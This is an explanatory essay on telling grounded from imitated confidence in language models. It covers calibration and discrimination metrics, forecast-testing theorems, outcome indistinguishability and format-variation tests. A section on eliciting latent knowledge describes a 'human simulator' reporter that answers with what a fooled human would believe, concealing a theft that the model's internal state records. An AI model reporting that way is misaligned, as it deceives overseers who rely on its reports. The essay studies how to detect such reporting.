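# How to tell whether a language model's stated confidence is grounded or imitated

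## What it means for a model's confidence to be grounded or imitated

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. When people ask a model how sure it is of an answer, it usually replies with a figure or a phrase, such as "80%" or "very likely". The reply is useful if it helps people decide which answers to accept and which to check, and that depends on how the model arrived at it.

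Suppose a user gives two models the same inspection report on a bridge and asks whether the bridge needs repair. Both say yes, with 80% confidence. Model A's figure depends on the corrosion readings in the report and would have been lower if the readings had been milder. Model B writes 80% because answers about inspection reports tend to include a figure like that, and it would have written the same figure without the readings. Model A's confidence is *grounded* because it depends on evidence about whether the answer is true, and would change in the right direction if that evidence changed. Model B's is *imitated* from what similar text usually says, so it stays the same when the evidence changes but the text looks similar. Since the two replies are identical, telling them apart requires knowing what each model would have written in a different case, which is much harder to check than whether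 the answer was right.

### The basic measures

*Stated confidence*, also called verbal or verbalized confidence, is the probability or confidence label that a model writes when asked how sure it is. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten labels tied to ranges, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

*Token probability* is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the words of its answer, regardless of what the model writes about its confidence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" If the output layer gives "True" a probability of 0.75, that is the token probability. Token probability measures how likely the words are, so a false claim can have a high one. In "Chocolate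 milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), every word follows naturally from the ones before it, but the claim is false.

A third signal, *agreement between repeated samples*, comes from asking the same question many times and taking the share of replies that match the answer. If 95 replies in 100 name David Fincher, agreement is 0.95; if 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40 for Fincher. The user has a hand in this number. A setting called temperature, T, controls how the model turns its raw scores x into probabilities:

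p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

As the sampling temperature T falls towards zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability and the replies agree almost perfectly, though the model's knowledge is unchanged. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 is the least arbitrary choice.

The remaining measures score confidence against the truth. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level: of the answers a model gives at 80%, 80 in 100 should be right. The usual error measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

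ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. A model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

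*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model gives two right answers 90% and 80% confidence and two wrong ones 85% and 70%, the right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

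Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, put 100% on every answer. It got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064. Yet a constant figure has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, and a reader could not have used it to find a single mistake. (A three-model example in the next section works through how far such scores go.)

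The signals also disagree. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples and confidence expressed in words, and that stated numbers were the worst. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One model it tested, Gemma-3-4B, answered about 16% of questions correctly, and its expected calibration error was 0.50 by token probability and 0.78 by stated confidence. So a model can have a signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

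### What a number can rest on

The least grounded kind of confidence is a general habit of sounding sure, which doesn't depend on the particular question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under a minimal prompt, models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *MetaFaith* (2025) describes the same habit in prose answers. Without a special instruction to express uncertainty, models often didn't hedge at all, even when they were very uncertain.

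A confidence figure can also rest on the type of question. Models do better in some subjects than in others, and a guess on a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They fed only the questions to a small text encoder of 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B, a different and far larger model, would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to Llama's workings and encoded little factual knowledge, but the classifier still reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets.

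Stated confidence is more closely grounded when it depends on the particular answer, not only on the question. A confidence figure based only on the question "What is the capital of Australia?" will be the same whether the model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) borrows a useful distinction from neuroscience. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the signal that produced the answer, which for a language model means token probability. On a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer after it is produced. Only a second-order system can commit to an answer and then detect that it is probably wrong.

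Confidence can also be grounded in the evidence supplied, as with the corrosion readings. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses short stories to test this. Each story gives some evidence and comes with a yes/no question. The model should convey certainty when the evidence settles the question and uncertainty when it does not.

Lastly, stated confidence can follow the model's own state, such as whether it recalled a fact or pieced together something plausible. You can't tell this from the question alone. Seo and colleagues illustrate the difference with SelfAware, an earlier dataset that was meant to test whether models know what they don't know. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every answerer, whether a model of one billion parameters, a model of 70 billion or a person, so spotting such questions takes reading comprehension but no self-knowledge.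 A confidence figure that follows the model's state would differ between two models facing the same question if only one had learned the fact. Researchers say a model has *privileged access* when it has information about itself that an outsider seeing the same input and output lacks. Privileged access need not involve anything like looking inward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a case in which a model distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones through a separate self-modelling circuit, without introspecting on its own activations.

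A model's stated confidence is grounded if it varies with the answer, the evidence or the model's state, but not if it merely reflects a habit of sounding sure. Confidence that varies only with the type of question is harder to classify. Question type is related to how often answers are correct on average, but it doesn't distinguish between questions of the same type. Such confidence is therefore grounded when we compare history questions with chemistry questions, but no better than a habit when we compare two history questions.

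Most stated confidence figures are probably partly grounded and partly imitated. A model might start from a customary 90%, lower it a little because the topic is obscure, and lower it further because it couldn't recall a definite answer. Hedging words show some of the same mixture. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), models ranked their hedges in much the same order across tasks, so the words carried some information. But the internal confidence behind a given word varied between datasets, and most of the stable ordering came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

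Seo and colleagues tried to measure a related mixture. They trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, then subtracted how well the question alone could predict this. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 and a prediction from the question alone reached 0.83, which leaves only 0.06 for anything specific to the model. This remainder is a rough guide because AUROC values do not strictly add. It also measures what a probe can read from the model's activations, and the model's stated confidence may reflect less of that information.

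### The objection from base rates

One can object that imitation, so described, is a good source of confidence. Actuaries and doctors get many of their numbers by matching a case to similar cases, and people don't dismiss those numbers as imitation. If a model is right on 80% of questions about nineteenth-century treaties, then 80% is a sensible figure for the next treaty question, however the model arrived at it. The result with the small text encoder strengthens the objection, since the encoder predicted Llama's errors fairly well without any access to Llama.

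How much it matters whether a model's stated confidence is grounded or imitated depends on its use. Keeling and Street distinguish between eliciting useful probabilities from a model and measuring how confident the model itself is. Imitated confidence is enough for a company that only wants calibrated numbers on a steady stream of similar questions. Researchers who want honest models need grounded confidence, and Keeling and Street show from researchers' stated aims that many have this goal.

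But the objection confuses how often claims of a certain kind turn out true with how often people attach a certain figure to such claims. Text supplies the second base rate far more directly than the first. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found that percentages spike at 50, 95 and 100. Phrases such as "95% confidence interval" and "100% organic" may partly explain this. When they read 100 uses of "100%" from question and answer posts, 44 came with a negation, 22 expressed uncertainty ("I'm not 100% sure") and only three expressed full certainty. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers, whose writers presumably knew more. A model that learned its figures from such patterns would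 have learned how people express confidence rather than how often their claims are true.

Now grant the objector the better base rate. Suppose the model recalls the treaty in half of all cases and is then right 95% of the time, and otherwise guesses from context and is right 65% of the time. Its accuracy over all treaties is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about half the treaties it is asked about, and 65% of the time about the rest. If it always writes 80%, it is perfectly calibrated on treaties as a whole but 15 points off on each one. That figure is imitated because it depends only on the type of question, whereas a grounded figure would be 95% or 65% depending on the treaty. The difference shows when a case is unusual for its type, such as an obscure treaty that the model happens to know well, or a routine-looking inspection report with one alarming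 reading.

Seo and colleagues have some evidence that knowledge of question types generalizes poorly to new subjects. When they split ParaRel so that the test questions came from subjects absent in training, the AUROC of the text encoder, which sees only the question, fell from 0.83 to 0.58, close to chance. The probe on Llama's own activations also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, but its lead over the text encoder grew from about 0.06 to 0.13. On a dataset of long-form answers, however, the probe's lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 under the same kind of split.

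The objection does complicate the definitions, though, because a model can sort cases into finer and finer types, such as treaties, then obscure treaties, then obscure treaties with two plausible dates. If the types are fine enough, they include everything that bears on the answer, and matching a case to its type becomes a way of weighing evidence. The difference between grounded and imitated confidence then depends on whether the features the model sorts by are relevant to the answer. In a report on whether a bridge needs repair, for example, the corrosion readings are relevant but the formality of the prose is not.

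### Where the worry came from

The worry that a model might only imitate well-founded confidence predates ChatGPT. Keeling and Street trace it to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who wrote that an honest model must do more than imitate the responses people would expect from a humble expert. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state probabilities. They warned that good calibration would not prove honesty, because a model could be well calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual".

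The first experiments tested models that have long since been replaced. Zhou and colleagues added phrases of certainty and doubt to prompts and measured the effect on accuracy. GPT-3 answered 42% of trivia questions correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The researchers suggested that models mimic the way people use such phrases. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment tested how a model responds to confident language in its input, so it is only indirect evidence about the confidence figures a model produces itself.

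Xiong and colleagues (2023, formally published in 2024) tested stated confidence in five models on eight datasets. It fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people talk, and they concluded that the models might be imitating human expression. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63; GPT-3 scored 0.52 and 0.51. The round numbers are weak evidence for imitation, because a well-informed person also says 85 and seldom 83. The paper's results on arithmetic problems are more informative. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while agreement among five samples reached 0.93, so the stated confidence reflected almost none of the information in the model's behaviour about which answers were wrong. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) finds that plain stated confidence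 still collapses onto a few values in newer models.

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) propose that models should imitate somewhat how people communicate uncertainty, with consistent wording that suits the listener. Confidence expressed this way can still be grounded, since a model can round to the nearest five a figure that it derived from evidence. However, their experiments also provide the best evidence from model outputs up to that point for the older worry that stated confidence is only imitated. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen before a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in words or in numbers or not at all. Before the monarch, they nearly always expressed it, often in both ways.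 Calibration also varied drastically from role to role. Some of these differences may come from following instructions, since a model told to play a nervous suspect will presumably sound like one.

Ulmer and colleagues also compared the models' hedging words and confidence figures with those in collections of text. Newspapers use the number 100 unusually often, and books and Reddit comments favour 50 more than scientific papers do. Hedging words that were common in these collections also tended to be common in the models' replies, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. For confidence figures, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. Ulmer and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on these collections. TracVC, a later study, tries to close this gap by tracing stated confidence to training examples.

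Some writers have since claimed more than these findings support. In the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues say there is good evidence that any correlation between a model's accuracy and the confidence it expresses in words is "simply a result of spurious features in training data". They cite Zhou and colleagues, who had said only that their results may suggest mimicry. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that promotes a rival type of model, also argues that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

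This strong version now looks hard to defend. Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The internal signals behind that confidence explained a substantial part of its variation that token probability did not. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. They may be right, but a signal that goes beyond token probability could still partly reflect the type of question. Separating the effect of question type from that of answer fit takes experiments that change one while holding the other fixed.

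## What scores on outputs alone can and cannot show

Every score in the last section comes from the same four columns: the question, the model's answer, its stated confidence, and whether the answer was right. If q, a, c and t stand for these, any score on a test of N questions is some function of the columns:

score = S[(q_1, a_1, c_1, t_1), …, (q_N, a_N, c_N, t_N)]

Two models that give the same answers with the same confidence get the same calibration, AUROC and Brier scores, and the same result on any other metric computed from those answers and confidences alone. Their scores also match within each subject. To tell the models apart, a tester needs either questions on which their replies differ or access to more than their replies.

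### Three models and 1,000 questions

Imagine three new models that take a test with 500 questions about capital cities and 500 about the dates of battles. All three give the same answers and get 700 right: 450 of the capitals and 250 of the dates.

Model A writes 0.7 every time. Model B writes 0.9 when it recalls a definite answer and 0.5 when it pieces together a plausible one. On this test, it happens to recall an answer for every capital and for none of the battle dates. Model C has only learned that questions about capitals tend to be easy and questions about battles hard, so it writes 0.9 for capitals and 0.5 for battles.

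Model A is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

and its AUROC is 0.5, as for any constant figure. Model B is perfectly calibrated too, but has a better (lower) Brier score:

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.17

Model B's 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones make 210,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 450 × 250 = 112,500 of them, and 85,000 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or about 0.74.

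Model C writes the same numbers as Model B, so it gets the same scores. The scores show that B's confidence is more informative than A's, but they can't show that B's is grounded in what it recalls while C's follows the type of question.

B and C would stay tied on another million questions with the same pattern, but different questions might separate them. Suppose the tester adds 100 questions about the capitals of small island territories, and the models recall nothing definite about them and get half right. Model B writes 0.5 and has a Brier score of 0.25 on these questions, while Model C still writes 0.9 and scores 0.41.

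A tester who picks questions at random may miss such cases. If B and C differ on one question in every thousand, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If it includes one, and C writes 0.9 instead of 0.5 for a wrong answer, C's average Brier score rises by only 0.0006. The tester therefore has to look for questions on which the models would differ.

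### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score combines two properties that are better kept apart. Let v be a confidence level that the model uses, n_v the number of answers at that level, a_v the share of those answers that are right, and a the share of all answers that are right. Then

Brier = Σ_v (n_v / N)(v − a_v)² − Σ_v (n_v / N)(a_v − a)² + a(1 − a)

The sum on the left is the calibration error, which is zero when every confidence level matches the accuracy of the answers given at that level. The sum in the middle is the *resolution*, which measures how far the confidence levels sort the answers into groups with different accuracy. The remaining term depends only on how many answers are right, so it is 0.21 for all three models.

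Model D sorts the questions exactly as Model B does, but it writes 0.6 where B writes 0.9 and 0.4 where B writes 0.5.

| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

A model's stated confidence can contain useful information even when its Brier score is poor. Model D scores worse than Model A, although A gives the same confidence for every answer and so doesn't help identify mistakes. Relabelling D's 0.6 as 0.9 and its 0.4 as 0.5 recovers B's score, but no relabelling could improve A's.

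Resolution still doesn't show what a model uses to tell cases apart. Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, for a Brier score of 0. Another gives 50% every day and scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first has any resolution. The first forecaster could have earned that perfect score by understanding the weather or by noticing that it rains on odd-numbered days.

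### How an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated

Model A at least had to learn that it gets 70% of questions right. A forecaster who gets feedback can become calibrated without knowing even that. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against "Nature", meaning whatever produces the outcomes. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain, and then it rains or stays dry.

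If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, every forecast can be off by at least 50 percentage points, because it could rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can avoid this. Over enough days, the stated probabilities can come as close as one likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the weather.

A simple strategy shows how this is possible. The forecaster divides the scale into bands ten points wide and forecasts only their midpoints (5%, 15%, 25% and so on). Suppose it has rained on 70 of the 100 days with a forecast of 55%, and on 50 of the 100 days with a forecast of 65%. Measured against 60%, the edge that the two bands share, the lower forecast has had ten rainy days too many and the higher one ten too few. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between them. If it rains, choosing 55%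 makes that forecast's record worse, while choosing 65% improves that forecast's record by the same amount. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The weather doesn't depend on the coin, so on average neither rain nor a dry day makes the records worse. When the two errors are unequal, the forecaster chooses each forecast with a probability inversely proportional to its error. When the record of some forecast already lies within its band, the forecaster uses that one. The forecaster can always do one or the other, because the lowest forecast can't have had too little rain for its band, nor the highest too much.

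The forecaster never learned anything about the weather. But the theorem applies only when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, can keep each random choice hidden until the outcome is settled, and has many rounds. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that the best error rate such strategies can guarantee in general shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

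Other tests share this weakness with calibration. Alvaro Sandroni proved a general result in 2003, which *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) restates. It covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a record of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities were, then some randomised strategy passes at least 95% of the time without any knowledge of them.

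The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew the probabilities that generate the outcomes, it could repeat them and pass the test. The theorem implies that, with the right random strategy, the forecaster does just as well without knowing them. The proof shows that this strategy exists but not how to construct it, so an ignorant forecaster may have no practical way to find it.

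### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, showed what a test needs to escape this problem. If a test is unlikely to reject correct forecasts and can't be passed ignorantly, it must use forecasts that depend on data nobody has observed when the verdict comes, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the chance of rain the day after is 80%; if not, 30%". A forecaster who only gives tomorrow's probability each day never supplies these. Olszewski and Sandroni then built a test, in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), that is unlikely to reject the truth and that no random choice of theories can reliably pass.

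Other solutions add a second forecaster. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The tester compares how much probability each gave to what happened. If one gave 80% to rain and the other 40%, a rainy day doubles the odds that the first is the informed one. Over time this identifies the informed forecaster, unless the two give nearly the same forecasts.

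*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. An informed forecaster passes whatever the others do, and an uninformed one fails for all but a small set (in a technical sense) of possible true processes. Of the three models, A fails this test, because when A writes 0.7 and B writes 0.9, the answers are right 90% of the time. The test can't distinguish B from C, because they always give the same confidence.

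*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) limits the forecaster's computing power instead. It describes a fast test and a process for which an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could solve very hard computational problems. Payments may also help screen out uninformed experts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that some contracts based on refuting an expert's theory can do this, but contracts based on verifying it can't.

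### Why a fixed language model is easier to test

None of these theorems applies directly to an ordinary language model. The ignorant forecaster succeeds by tracking its record and correcting for past errors. A model with fixed weights that answers each question in a separate conversation gets no feedback on its earlier answers, so it can't offset past overconfidence by stating lower confidence on the next question. If it is calibrated on new questions, it has learned something about how often it is right, even if that is only a single number, as with Model A. Good calibration is therefore stronger evidence of such knowledge in this kind of model than in the theorems' forecaster, though the model may know very little about its own accuracy.

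Feedback can still affect a model's stated confidence in other ways. When developers reward calibration during training, they repeatedly correct the model, and it may learn its usual accuracy on each type of question, as Model C did. A user who marks every answer in a long conversation also gives the model a record it can use to adjust its confidence. And a company that tests many versions on one benchmark and releases the best-calibrated one has used the outcomes to choose it, even though the model never saw them.

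A fixed language model is also easier to test than a weather forecaster in that the tester can create a situation that hasn't happened, for instance by editing a report, and run the model again. Olszewski and Sandroni showed the value of forecasts for such situations. The parallel is loose, since their theorem concerns forecasts about future data and an edited report is a different input.

### What more access gives the tester

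Dwork and colleagues study fixed predictors, so their framework fits language models more closely. A predictor gives each individual a probability of some outcome. For stated confidence, the individual is a question and the model's answer to it, and the outcome is that the answer is right.

Now suppose someone replaces the real marks on a test with fake ones. Where the model wrote 0.9, the fake mark is "right" with probability 0.9. The predictor has *outcome indistinguishability* if no test T in some chosen class can tell real marks from fake ones by more than a small margin ε:

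|Pr(T = 1 on real marks) − Pr(T = 1 on fake marks)| ≤ ε

Model A fails a simple test of this kind. Let T be 1 when a question is about a capital and its mark is "right". The probability that T is 1 is 0.45 with real marks and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with fake marks from Model A, a gap of 0.10. With fake marks from B or C, the probability is also 0.45, so the gap is zero.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access with the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. With *no access*, the board sees patients' files and outcomes but not the predictions. With *sample access*, it also sees the prediction for each of those patients. With *oracle access*, it can also run the program on other patients. With *code access*, it can read the program itself. An ordinary benchmark gives the tester of a language model sample access. Being able to ask the model any question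 amounts to oracle access, and having its weights amounts to code access.

Passing at the sample-access level is essentially equivalent to *multi-calibration*, which means being calibrated overall and within each of many subgroups. So even a clever tester with sample access is in effect checking calibration one subgroup at a time. Every such check gives the same result for B and C on the original 1,000 questions.

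Oracle access allows much stronger tests, because the tester can use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with cliques, which are groups in a network whose members are all linked to each other. A tester can count the cliques of four people by counting the cliques of three among each person's friends, adding up the results and dividing by four. Once the tester has checked the predictor's information about cliques of three, they can use it to check cliques of four, then five, and so on, including counts that would take far too long to work out alone.

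Predictors are much harder to build when they must pass tests with oracle access, meaning tests that can query the predictor. Dwork and colleagues find a test that the current predictor fails, use it to correct the predictor, and repeat for at most about 1/ε² rounds. With sample access, the predictor's size grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. With oracle access, each correction has to include a copy of the current predictor for every query the test makes, so a test that makes q queries multiplies the size by roughly q each round. Dwork and colleagues also prove, under an assumption about clique counting, that no construction can avoid this kind of growth in general. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should at least be able to query it.

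That is a good argument for access, but outcome indistinguishability is not the same as grounded confidence. Suppose a tester with oracle access finds that Model C's figure depends only on the question type. This is equally true whether the marks are real or fake, so by itself it doesn't help to tell them apart. Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that a predictor can pass and still be an "incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". A test for grounded confidence has to use the same access differently, by changing the evidence and checking whether the figure changes accordingly.

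Their framework also shows that a constant figure can be the best forecast available. Suppose half of all cases are certain to turn out one way and half the other, but telling them apart would take more computing than is feasible. Then nobody can do better than forecasting 50% for every case.

### The hardness assumption after October 2026

The lower bound for oracle access assumes that counting cliques of size k in a network of n members takes time that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k. Dwork and colleagues cite several reasons to believe this. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. A much faster way to find cliques would contradict ETH, and a much faster way to count them would contradict #ETH, the matching hypothesis about counting solutions.

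Both hypotheses are now known to be false. OpenAI's AI refuted ETH in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both algorithms also count solutions, so they refute #ETH too. Dwork and colleagues also cite as a reason the k-SUM conjecture, about how long it takes to find k numbers in a list that add up to zero. That reason is now weaker too. Computational Complexity's blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes an algorithm from Anthropic that solves the case of three numbers in time n^1.9992, slightly below the conjectured minimum of n². The improvement is so small that a slightly weaker conjecture could replace the original.

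The lower bound has lost support, but nobody has refuted it. Lance Fortnow, who co-wrote the 2009 paper on forecast testing, points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Although fast clique counting would have given a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a fast algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically speed up clique counting. OpenAI's algorithm has also had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is just an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

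Dwork and colleagues also have a lower bound that assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE instead of ETH. This assumption means roughly that some problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory can't be solved in a reasonable amount of time, even with random choices. The result is weaker because it involves outcomes that nobody can compute quickly and a much smaller margin ε. Neither the equivalence between sample access and multi-calibration nor the tie between B and C needs a hardness assumption.

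### Two reporters that agree throughout training

Someone with full access to a model's internals still has to interpret them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the diamond appears safe whatever has happened to it. The model's internal state may contain the information that a thief has taken the diamond, even though the predicted video still shows it in place.

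Developers could try to extract this information by training a *reporter*, an added component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers, and they can only judge situations they understand. One possible reporter is a *direct translator*, which puts the information in the model's internal state into words. Another is a *human simulator*, which answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters agree on every situation that people judge correctly, so training gives no reason to prefer the translator. They give different answers when the video would fool a person.

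Model B is like the translator, and Model C is like the simulator if its figures are the ones people would expect for each type of question. This resemblance is less worrying for trivia, because developers have an answer key and can add questions on which the two would differ. It is more worrying for questions that nobody can check, such as whether an unfamiliar proof strategy will work, because people can only reward confidence that looks reasonable to them.

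A reporter's answers can depend on the model's internal state without conveying what the model knows, so checking for that dependence may not catch the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, includes proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the internal state, along with a counterexample. A reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Similarly, a model's stated confidence could vary between 75% and 85% as its internal state changed, without being any higher for answers that were better grounded.

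## Asking for the same confidence in different formats

A tester who can query a model freely can keep the question and answer fixed and change only how they ask for confidence. The scale, wording and language of that request make up its *elicitation format*. A model that bases its stated confidence on a stable internal estimate should report much the same confidence whether the user asks for a percentage, a score out of 20 or a phrase. If it instead imitates similar text, its confidence should shift towards the answers most common in each format, such as 95 for a percentage or "likely" for a phrase.

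The same confidence sometimes requires a different number on a different scale. Suppose a scale runs from 60, meaning no confidence, to 100, meaning absolute certainty. A model that is 75% sure should write 75 on an ordinary percentage scale and 90 on this one. A model that writes 95 on both out of habit has in effect lowered its stated confidence from 95% to 87.5%.

### A procedure

The tester first collects one answer to each question. Then, in separate conversations, the tester shows the model the question and that same answer and asks for its confidence in a different format each time. The tester must also credit the answer to the same speaker each time, because models state more confidence in an answer credited to the assistant than in one credited to the user, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports.

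Next, the tester maps all the replies to one scale from 0 to 1. For a reply c on a scale from l to u, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, use

ĉ = (c − l) / (u − l)

If the model was asked for the probability that its answer is wrong, the tester subtracts that number from 1. To convert phrases to numbers, the tester uses a table of values. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7, so the tester can count it as 0.65.

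Finally, the tester compares two kinds of variation. Let W be the variance of the mapped figures across formats for a single question, averaged over questions. Let B be the variance between the questions' average figures. The share of variation that comes from the questions is then

share = B / (B + W)

Suppose two models, E and F, each use three formats to rate their confidence in two answers, one about a capital city and one about the date of a battle.

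| Model and question | Percentage | Phrase | Chance of being wrong | Mapped figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, capital | 90% | Almost certain | 15% | 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 |
| E, battle | 60% | Likely | 45% | 0.60, 0.65, 0.55 |
| F, capital | 95% | Highly likely | 40% | 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 |
| F, battle | 95% | Very good chance | 40% | 0.95, 0.75, 0.60 |

For Model E, B is 0.0225 and W is about 0.0017, so the share is 0.93. For Model F, B is 0.0003 and W is 0.021, so the share is 0.01. Model F's figures depend almost entirely on how the user asks, even though its percentage looks as confident as any other.

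A real test needs far more questions and a control, in which the tester repeats each request word for word. A model that samples its replies will vary a little even when the format stays the same, so only variation beyond that amount is an effect of the format.

### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common confidence scores made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

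Dai and Wang tested how strongly the models favour particular numerals by giving them scales with unusual endpoints, including 0 to 73 and 14 to 86. Only about a fifth of the whole numbers on each of these two scales are multiples of five. GPT-5.2 wrote a multiple of five 94% of the time on the ordinary scale, 77% on the scale from 0 to 73 and 72% on the scale from 14 to 86. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share of figures that fell well outside the limits ranged from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 21% for Qwen3-30B.

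The scale from 60 to 100 gave a similar result. All six models bunched their figures near the top, whereas a model that understood the scale would have spread them over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered about 3% of the scale, or just over one point.

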